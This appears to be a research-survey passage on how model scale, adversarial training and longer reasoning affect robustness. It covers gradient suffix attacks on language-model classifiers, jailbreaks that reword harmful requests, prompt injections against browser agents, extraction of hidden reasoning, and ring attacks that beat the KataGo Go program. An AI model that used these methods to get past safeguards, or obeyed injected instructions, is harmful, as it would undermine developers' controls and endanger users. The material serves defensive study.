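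Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers by training each on 20,000 examples of a task with two possible answers. The six tasks were recognizing spam email, telling whether an IMDB film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and identifying the longer of two words. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers make it easy to tell whether an attack succeeded, and even tiny ones are competent. The smallest Pythia classified 98% of emails correctly, whereas only the Qwen models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack.

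All three attacks add a short string, usually gibberish, to the end of the input. The weakest tries random strings. The strongest uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, so it needs access to the weights. The third builds up a string using only the model's outputs.

### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on judging harmlessness, but not on Spam and not clearly on judging helpfulness.

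The word-length result fits poorly with the idea that ordinary and adversarial errors have a common cause. Accuracy on that task rose from about 88% for the smallest Pythia model to 96% for the largest, but the largest was no harder to attack.

On the refusal task, larger Qwen models were consistently more robust. The chat versions had already had safety training, so this isn't evidence that scale alone improves robustness. Howe and colleagues think larger models learned more from that training.

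### What more attack compute achieves

Attackers get much more predictable results from scale. Let $\rho$ be the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack. Across models, sizes and attacks, Howe and colleagues found roughly straight lines of the form

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b .$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by $10^a$. If $a$ were 1, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 9% of the time with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. A model that looks safe when attackers use a given amount of compute may therefore not be safe when they use more.

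Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more steps to reach the same success rate, while attacks on Qwen models of different sizes needed about the same number. Each step also takes more compute on a larger model, so Howe and colleagues divided the attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model. Attacking larger models still usually took more compute relative to pretraining, and the slope $a$ was often smaller. But size hardly affected the slope for the gradient attack on the password and word-length tasks. On Spam, the attack that uses only outputs gained more from extra compute on larger models.

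### Adversarial training at different sizes

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They made the attack stronger from round to round. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. The improvement persisted against an attack with twice as many steps as any used in training.

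These gains took little compute. Before adversarial training, an attack on Pythia that used 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded half the time on the Spam task. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example took more compute to attack and train on. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) later estimated from the same data that a model ten times larger needs about four times the compute. Small and large models started at different levels of robustness but improved at similar rates, so larger models kept any initial advantage without extending it. Even a model with 7.6 million parameters became robust to this attack, so its earlier fragility wasn't due to a lack of capacity.

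Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most experiments with image classifiers. A likely reason is that a language model can learn to ignore a gibberish suffix without losing any information useful for the task, while an image classifier that ignores fragile pixel patterns may lose some.

### When the attack changes

The perturbation set in these experiments is very simple, since the attacker can only add a short string at the end. Real attackers can do much more, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks not used in training.

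Training against the gradient attack also protected models of every size from the weaker attack that uses only outputs. Training against random strings helped much less. It reduced the gradient attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small Pythia models and had less effect on larger ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models still had to learn the simple rule of ignoring odd endings, which larger models had already learned.

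They then moved the string from the end of the input. When it came 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, although this test took a lot of compute and they ran it only once per model. Scale therefore helped models generalize to a slightly different threat model but not to a very different one.

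When the perturbation set is known, neither data nor computation seems to be a serious obstacle here, since training on about a thousand attacked examples made most attacks fail. It is much harder to make the training attacks representative of what attackers will do, and most of the theorems do not address this problem.

### Attack and defence on one plot

Both sides can increase their compute, so it matters who gains more from doing so. Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute $A$ needed for a 2% success rate on an input against the compute $D$ that the developer had spent on adversarial training. With logarithmic axes, a straight line of slope $s$ means

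$$A = k\,D^{s},$$

where $k$ depends on the model. At $s=1$, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the developer does. In their experiments, the slope was below 1 at every model size.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. When the developer doubles $D$, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5}\approx1.41$ times as much compute to keep its 2% success rate. If both sides double their compute ten times, each uses 1,024 times as much as before, but the attacker needs only 32 times as much to stay at 2%, so it has 32 times the compute it needs. If the odds of success are proportional to attack compute, its success rate rises from 2% to about 40%.

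This calculation keeps the model size fixed. On larger models, the line tended to move up and to the left, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. If a model ten times larger has a line four times higher, a developer who increases both model size and adversarial training tenfold multiplies the compute the attacker needs by $10^{0.5}\times4\approx12.6$. An attacker whose compute also grew tenfold would fall behind, even though the slope for each model is still 0.5. Howe and colleagues therefore think defence could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

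One reason for caution is that the horizontal axis leaves out the compute needed to pretrain a larger model, though developers may be willing to spend that compute for other reasons. Part of the upward shift in raw compute occurs because a larger model takes more compute to run. An attacker can avoid this by preparing the attack on a smaller model, if the attack transfers to the larger one. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. On the other hand, adversarial training is done once and protects the model on every input, while this attacker must spend compute again for each input it attacks.

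### Longer reasoning as a defence

Developers can also use more compute while the model is running. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied only how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, with no adversarial training for the tasks they tested. In the simplest test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker used to push for a different answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of the attack fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also defeated most *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model has to read, in this case a web page.

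Extra reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An automated attacker that learned from its failures usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Often it reworded the request to remove any sign of bad intent, so that answering it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Some of these successes may not be failures of robustness, because the rewording changed the right answer, as the alterations did on Zhang and colleagues' strips. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar input. It can't replace a missing rule or make a vague one precise.

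In another experiment, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with the three levels in between all close to 16. When successful prompts were retried at other levels, they worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts people needed, but did not prevent successful attacks.

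Attackers can target the length of a model's reasoning. Persuading the model to think less worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs with the longest reasoning than on typical inputs, apparently because the model had got stuck in an unproductive loop. Unusually short or long reasoning is easy to detect, so developers can monitor for both.

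### Why prior robust training matters

Reasoning was a weaker defence against altered images. Even at the highest level of reasoning that OpenAI tested, attacks fooled a version of o1 with vision on 39% of images, down from 46%. In October 2025, McDonald, Lei and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. A model can follow a defensive instruction only if it still understands the attacked input, and it is more likely to understand that input if its training data included something similar. Extra inference-time compute should therefore help most when a model is already fairly robust.

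To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three similar models that answer questions about images and had received different amounts of adversarial training. In one experiment, an attacker used gradients to change an image until the model named the wrong shape, color or texture. The researchers added an instruction to trust a written description of the object, and repeated the description up to five times to increase computation. In another experiment, they gave the models 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool different models, and asked them to answer either directly or after reasoning step by step.

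| Model | Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, no instruction | Attack steps needed, five repetitions | Accuracy on altered images, direct answer | Accuracy on altered images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The attack-step results support the hypothesis well. Repeating the description hardly helped the ordinary model, but it more than doubled the number of steps needed to attack the most robust one. It also helped the lightly trained model when the image changes were smaller, which are closer to normal training data. The evidence from the 200 altered images is weaker, because the gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points are too similar to distinguish reliably with so few images.

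Size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training. On a harder version of the same test, with 1,000 possible answers, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on altered images from 27.0% to only 27.5% for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 13% to 18% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On unaltered images, it raised accuracy by 5 and 10.5 percentage points, respectively. McDonald and colleagues also gave the vision component of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model light adversarial training. Longer reasoning had barely improved the model's robustness before this training, but improved it significantly afterward.

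### When reasoning helps the attacker

Wu and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and limited their reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. When they judged only the final answer, more reasoning usually improved robustness. QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of prompt injections at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest, and the share of attempts in which it protected a secret in its instructions rose from 60% to 80%. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed. The lowest limit cuts these models off long before they would normally stop, so part of the gain may come from letting them work as designed.

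The results reversed when Wu and colleagues looked at the reasoning itself. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the probability that a text of $L$ tokens does so is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L .$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, the share of prompt injections that left no trace in one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret password or dangerous instructions can do harm as soon as they appear in visible reasoning, but an injected command has no effect if the model mentions it and then ignores it.

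Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but that doesn't remove the risk if the model uses tools while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, one model avoided every unsafe tool call with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of them with 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. Participants in a public competition extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times per model, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

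### Counting the attacker's cost

In classical computer security, a system's *work factor* is the amount of computation needed to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating language models by the same measure. Most tests report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries, but one step of a gradient attack can take many times as much compute as sending a ready-made prompt. The paper instead plots the success rate against total compute, including that of any second model that helps write the attack, and uses the plot to find how much an attacker needs to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

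They applied this to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the compute needed for 50% success, in trillions of operations, and the success rate after ten queries.

| Attack | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Success on smallest model | Success on largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
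| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute. Most of that increase comes from running a larger model, since each step of the attack runs the target on more than a hundred candidate strings. If the attacker chose the method that needed the least compute, the number of operations needed to reach 50% rose only from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion, which a modern graphics processor can perform in about a second. An attacker can also prepare strings on the smallest model and use them on another. This worked on 15% of requests to a newer model with 8 billion parameters, but more compute didn't raise that figure.

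Differences in training had effects as large as differences in size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model after each of three stages of training that followed pretraining. The templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third, which produced the finished model. They also tested a 4-billion-parameter model that had extra safety training on harmful prompts in ordinary language. Rewritten prompts succeeded less often against this model than against the original, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. As in the experiments of Howe and colleagues, training against one kind of attack did not guarantee protection against a very different kind.

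### More recent size comparisons

Newer studies don't show a consistent benefit from size either. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on 480 prompts with injected instructions. Among models that did the intended task well, the attack success rate rose with size to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion, though the largest model ran at reduced numerical precision. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did the intended task equally well but followed the injected instructions 27.1% of the time.

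*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models from different families. The larger models tended to be more robust, but with so few models the correlation ($-0.64$) could easily be due to chance. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 30.8% of the time on a Llama model less than half its size, so the developer's training choices probably mattered more than the number of parameters.

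Size can also make an attack more likely to work, because the model has to be capable enough to do what the attacker wants. Zaremba and colleagues saw a similar effect with reasoning when an attacker asked o1-mini for seven times the correct answer. The attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't work out what to do. More reasoning at first made the attack succeed more often, and still more reasoning defeated it. The same effect could explain why prompt injection succeeded more often as Qwen models grew to 7 billion parameters.

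Results are more favourable to larger models for random changes, which don't depend on the model following anyone's instructions. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, splitting the text of multilingual mathematics problems into unusual tokens reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's performance by 21.1% and a 14-billion-parameter model's by 16.2%. The two models scored almost the same on normally split text, so robustness improved with size here even though ordinary accuracy didn't.

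### Classifiers, fixed attacks and small models

The classifiers of Howe and colleagues resemble the filters that companies place around a chatbot more than the chatbot itself. The results are therefore directly useful for filters, but a chatbot can fail in many more ways. Attackers can rephrase a request or spread it over a conversation, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. The refusal task is closer to how a chatbot is used, but it covers only one model family and can't separate the effect of size from that of safety training.

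Most of these experiments also use attacks designed before the defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues redesigned their attacks for each of 12 published defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although attacks had almost never succeeded in the original tests. In a scaling experiment, a fixed attack can distort the trend as well as the robustness measured for each model. If it misses more weaknesses in larger models, the results will overstate how much scale improves robustness.

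Finally, the models are small by the standards of 2026. The largest one that Howe and colleagues attacked had 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as DeepMind's Chinchilla had in 2022, and they adversarially trained only models with up to 11.6 billion. Commercial developers also combine such training with separate filters, which the curves don't include. The point at which defence might gain the advantage is outside the range they tested, so confirming it would require adversarially training much larger models and testing them with attacks that adapt to them.

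## Experiments with Go programs

Go programs let researchers run adaptive attacks on a system that is much better at its task than people. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The usual target is KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search that uses the network to look ahead. It learned by *self-play*, playing millions of games against itself.

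### Why Go is a favourable test

Two of the explanations for fragility don't apply to Go. A robust player exists, because Go is a finite game without chance or hidden information, and the usual scoring prevents draws. From every position, one side can therefore force a win, and a perfect player would never lose from a winning position. Robustness also doesn't conflict with accuracy, since perfect play is both robust and accurate.

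Game theorists measure a player's worst case by its *exploitability*. Write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the share of games that program $\pi$ wins against opponent $\sigma$ when each plays Black half the time. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\tfrac12-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma).$$

A perfect player wins at least half its games against anyone, so its exploitability is zero. If some opponent beats a program 97% of the time, the program's exploitability is at least 0.47. As with robust error, any particular attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

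The adversary also has little freedom, since it can only place a stone or pass on its turn. One would expect self-play to help, because it resembles adversarial training. Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy.

None of this guarantees a robust player that anyone can afford to train or run. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so perfect play is infeasible and every program must have some weaknesses. A program that plays better than people may still be far from perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) mentions two programs for the board game awari that were reputed to play almost perfectly. When checked against a database of perfect play, they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. The interesting questions in Go are how much effort it takes to find a weakness and how bad the resulting mistakes are.

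A match in July 2026 gives some idea of KataGo's lead over people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up part of the handicap even in the games it lost.

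### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries by *victim-play*. An adversary starts with random weights, plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It starts against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to stronger versions and then to versions that search more deeply.

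The first adversary got KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against the network playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. A simple rule against premature passing stopped this attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected program. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the protected program and found a more serious weakness.

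The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players, yet the second adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it must be winning by exploiting a particular mistake KataGo makes rather than through general playing strength.

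### Rings of stones

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a closed ring, with some of the adversary's own stones inside, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few empty points left next to them, and even a novice can learn to do this. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and takes the whole group off the board. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

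Two other superhuman programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low but far higher than such a weak player should achieve, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

People can adapt the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, whereas Shin needed two extra stones to beat a later version by ordinary play. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

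Timbers and colleagues, a separate team, used a similar training method against a private copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that the method beat AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions that contained the ring attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary, but after the adversary trained further against the improved program, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move.

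*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested a version of KataGo that had a full year of this training. The original adversary never beat this version, but retraining the adversary raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one. A second adversary exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from capturing one in return. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though this version already plays better than people at 64.

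The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The program played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Given at least 16 visits, it usually beat every adversary it had trained against. But they then trained a new adversary from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, with no access to the intermediate rounds and less than 5% of the program's compute. The new adversary also learned a ring attack, and it won 81% of games against the program at 512 visits.

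The defence also seems to have reduced the program's ordinary skill. At 4,096 visits each, the program that the arms race started from beat the final one in 66% of games. Robustness and skill need not conflict in Go, but a network of fixed size with limited training may still lose some of one while gaining the other. Tseng and colleagues had also simplified the self-play settings, which could explain part of the loss.

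The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolution caused the vulnerability, because it might lead a network to judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large groups. The transformer program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. Even at 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary that used another ring attack.

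The table gives the adversaries' win rates at different amounts of search. The compute shares count all of an adversary's training, including the training of earlier versions. They are also based on a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the original adversary's share from 14% to 10%.

| Program attacked | Adversary | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
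|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Adversary from round nine | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
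| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

An attacker who repeated a program's whole training would use 100% of its training compute and get an opponent of equal strength, which would win half its games. Most of the adversaries won more often than that with far less compute. The transformer is the exception because its own training was so short, but even there, adapting the existing adversary took less compute than training the program.

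### How far deeper search helps

This form of inference-time compute helps more against some attacks than others. After the nine rounds, eight times as much search cut the new adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. More search also weakens the gift attack, probably because the consequences of the mistake appear within two or three moves.

Extra search weakens the best ring attacks much less. Against the May 2024 version, 16 times as much search lowered the adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%, which reduces its odds of winning from 3:1 to about 1.3:1. If each further sixteenfold increase reduced the odds by the same factor, getting the win rate down to 1% would take a further increase of about six million times. The program from the arms race still lost 42% of its games to the ninth adversary at 65,536 visits.

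Wang and colleagues tested the most search on the undefended program. It lost 82% of games at a million visits per move and 72% at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. They played only 50 games at each level, so the true loss rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

The likely reason is that the search relies on the same faulty network to select lines of play and evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search explores little of the play that would capture it. Tseng and colleagues also found that a program needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search, although the adversaries play far worse Go than the copy does.

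### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play offers too little variety. When a program plays itself, its opponent has the same weaknesses. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither is likely to attack it, so the training games contain few examples that would correct the mistake. This would explain why the weakness appears in so many programs trained by self-play and why it persisted after the change to a transformer.

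A later experiment suggests that self-play isn't essential to this vulnerability. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players instead of self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other combined convolutional and transformer layers. Both then played Wang and colleagues' original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of 720 games. It was fairly small and may have lost some games for other reasons. Dangerous rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of relevant examples could explain the vulnerability in both self-play and human-trained networks.

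The mixed network lost only 23.91% of its games, so architecture seems to matter. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it, and the earlier defences had also looked good until someone trained new adversaries against them.

A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training supplied many examples and still didn't produce a general rule. The attacks that beat the defended programs differ in the size of the ring, its position and the shape of the stones inside. People hardly notice these differences and handle all the variants equally easily. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the feature the rings share. That feature is simple enough for amateurs to learn and use, which is also evidence against a computational barrier, at least for ring attacks.

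Wang and colleagues looked for the feature inside KataGo by comparing the network's activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Adversarial training also changed the activity of those channels. The faulty computation may therefore be fairly localized, but nobody has yet used this to repair it.

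Another possible explanation is that the programs received too little adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much compute on the attacks in their arms race as on the defence. By their figures, the nine rounds of defence took less than 2% as much compute as the program's original training. Each round also produced only one adversary, and once it found a variant that worked, its training did little to push it towards others. Nine adversaries cover very few of the many possible ring positions.

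Many varied attacks that take little compute to produce would test this explanation better than more rounds of the same kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't require training an adversary to search for situations in which a game-playing program fails. If it worked on Go, it could supply such attacks. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different opponents, which has worked well in other games.

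The most plausible account combines these explanations. Ordinary training rarely includes a ring in danger, and the networks generalize poorly from the few kinds they are trained on. If so, much more varied adversarial training might work, but the experiments so far can't show how much would be enough.

### More skill and more defence

KataGo's training history partly separates the effects of skill and defence. Between March 2023 and February 2024, its main series of networks went from 5.0 to 9.4 billion training steps. The networks got stronger and also trained on older ring positions, but one retrained adversary could successfully attack all those released in this period. Wu then added positions from that adversary's games to the training data, which protected the networks better than the earlier, more general training had. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from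 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero.

The protection was again narrow. Tseng and colleagues trained an older adversary further against the May 2024 network, using about 0.7% as much compute as the network's own training. This produced the adversary that won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

Defence did make attacks harder in some cases. In the arms-race experiment, the new adversary made hardly any progress at high visit counts, where the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended program. Wang and colleagues likewise needed more compute for each gain in win rate against an adversarially trained network, and they consider it plausible that much more such training would make KataGo take too much compute to exploit. Howe and colleagues measured how the attacker's compute grows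 with the defender's for language models, but nobody has done this for Go.

KataGo has improved considerably since these tests. Its training site listed more than 95 million training games by July 2026, and the project began using a larger and stronger network for self-play in April. It has since released transformer networks that, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, give significantly stronger analysis with the same amount of search. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was small and briefly trained, so its failure is weak evidence of how robust the new networks are. No one appears to have published results for a newly trained adversary against the 2026 networks.

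Even this test couldn't isolate the effect of skill, because every official network since December 2022 has trained on ring positions. Researchers would need to train a series of increasingly strong programs without those positions and attack each with the same compute. They could then repeat the series with a fixed share of adversarial games in the training data and see whether the compute an attacker needs rises faster than in the first series.

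## Observations of frontier models in use

The effects of skill and defence were hard to separate in KataGo because both improved together, and they are even harder to separate in the strongest language models. A new model usually differs from the previous one in size, data and training against attacks, and the laboratory may also have changed the filters used with it. These filters are separate classifiers that scan what the model reads or writes and intervene when they detect an attack or a forbidden request.

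Most published figures on robustness come from *system cards*, the reports laboratories write about their tests of a new model. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on prompt injection, so most of the evidence concerns its Claude models. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered the subject in one section, on known attacks against the model's connections to other services. The card also used a different kind of score, so the two companies' results are difficult to compare.

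### The model and its filters

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it published a comparison that separates the effect of the model from that of its filters. It tested four models as browser agents, which carry out tasks on websites and can encounter malicious instructions on any page. An automated attacker combined methods already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

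| Model | No filters | Original filters | Improved filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The rate fell from 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the original filters to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved ones, a factor of 7.6. The better model accounts for a factor of only 1.4, and the better filters account for the remaining factor of 5.4.

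Without filters, Opus 4.5 was clearly the most robust of the four models, which is consistent with robustness improving with scale. The other three fit that pattern less well, because Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than both Sonnet models. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Haiku is its small, cheap line. Haiku's lead could be due to chance, since it is only about two standard errors even if we treat every attempt as independent.

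Even the column without filters reflects adversarial training as well as scale. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic put malicious instructions into simulated web pages and rewarded the model for refusing to follow them. Opus 4.5 may have received more of this training, or better examples, than Sonnet 4.

### What repeated attempts add

Attackers can often try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt at a strong prompt injection succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in 38% of cases with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attempts are therefore far from independent, because some situations are easy to exploit while others remain secure after a hundred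 attempts. This also means we can't calculate a model's resistance to a persistent attacker from its single-attempt rate.

The rates for rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were as high as 92%. These were all leading models of the same period, so differences in training probably matter at least as much as differences in general capability.

One model's robustness can also vary greatly with how it is used and how many attempts an attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts without filters. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without filters and 57.1% with them.

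### Successive models and changing tests

By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting much higher rates for browser agents without filters. VentureBeat gives 50.7% per attempt for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that was not yet on sale. Opus 4.8 probably wasn't four times as easy to hijack as Opus 4.5. It is more likely that the test was harder, so we shouldn't combine figures from different system cards into one trend.

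Within the May test, the most capable model was also by far the most robust. But filters made an even larger difference, reducing the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. With filters on and reasoning off, the rate was zero. OpenAI's earlier experiments generally found that longer reasoning helps against prompt injection, and the difference between 0.5% and zero is too small to be strong evidence against that.

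No prompt injection attacks succeeded against Opus 5, the next model in the line, across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is barely an improvement on Opus 4.8 if filters were running, but if they weren't, the model itself had become much more robust. Other results suggest that the model did improve. On a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and Anthropic found that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its suite of safety tests for agents.

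Zero failures in 129 scenarios is still weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also don't choose situations at random.

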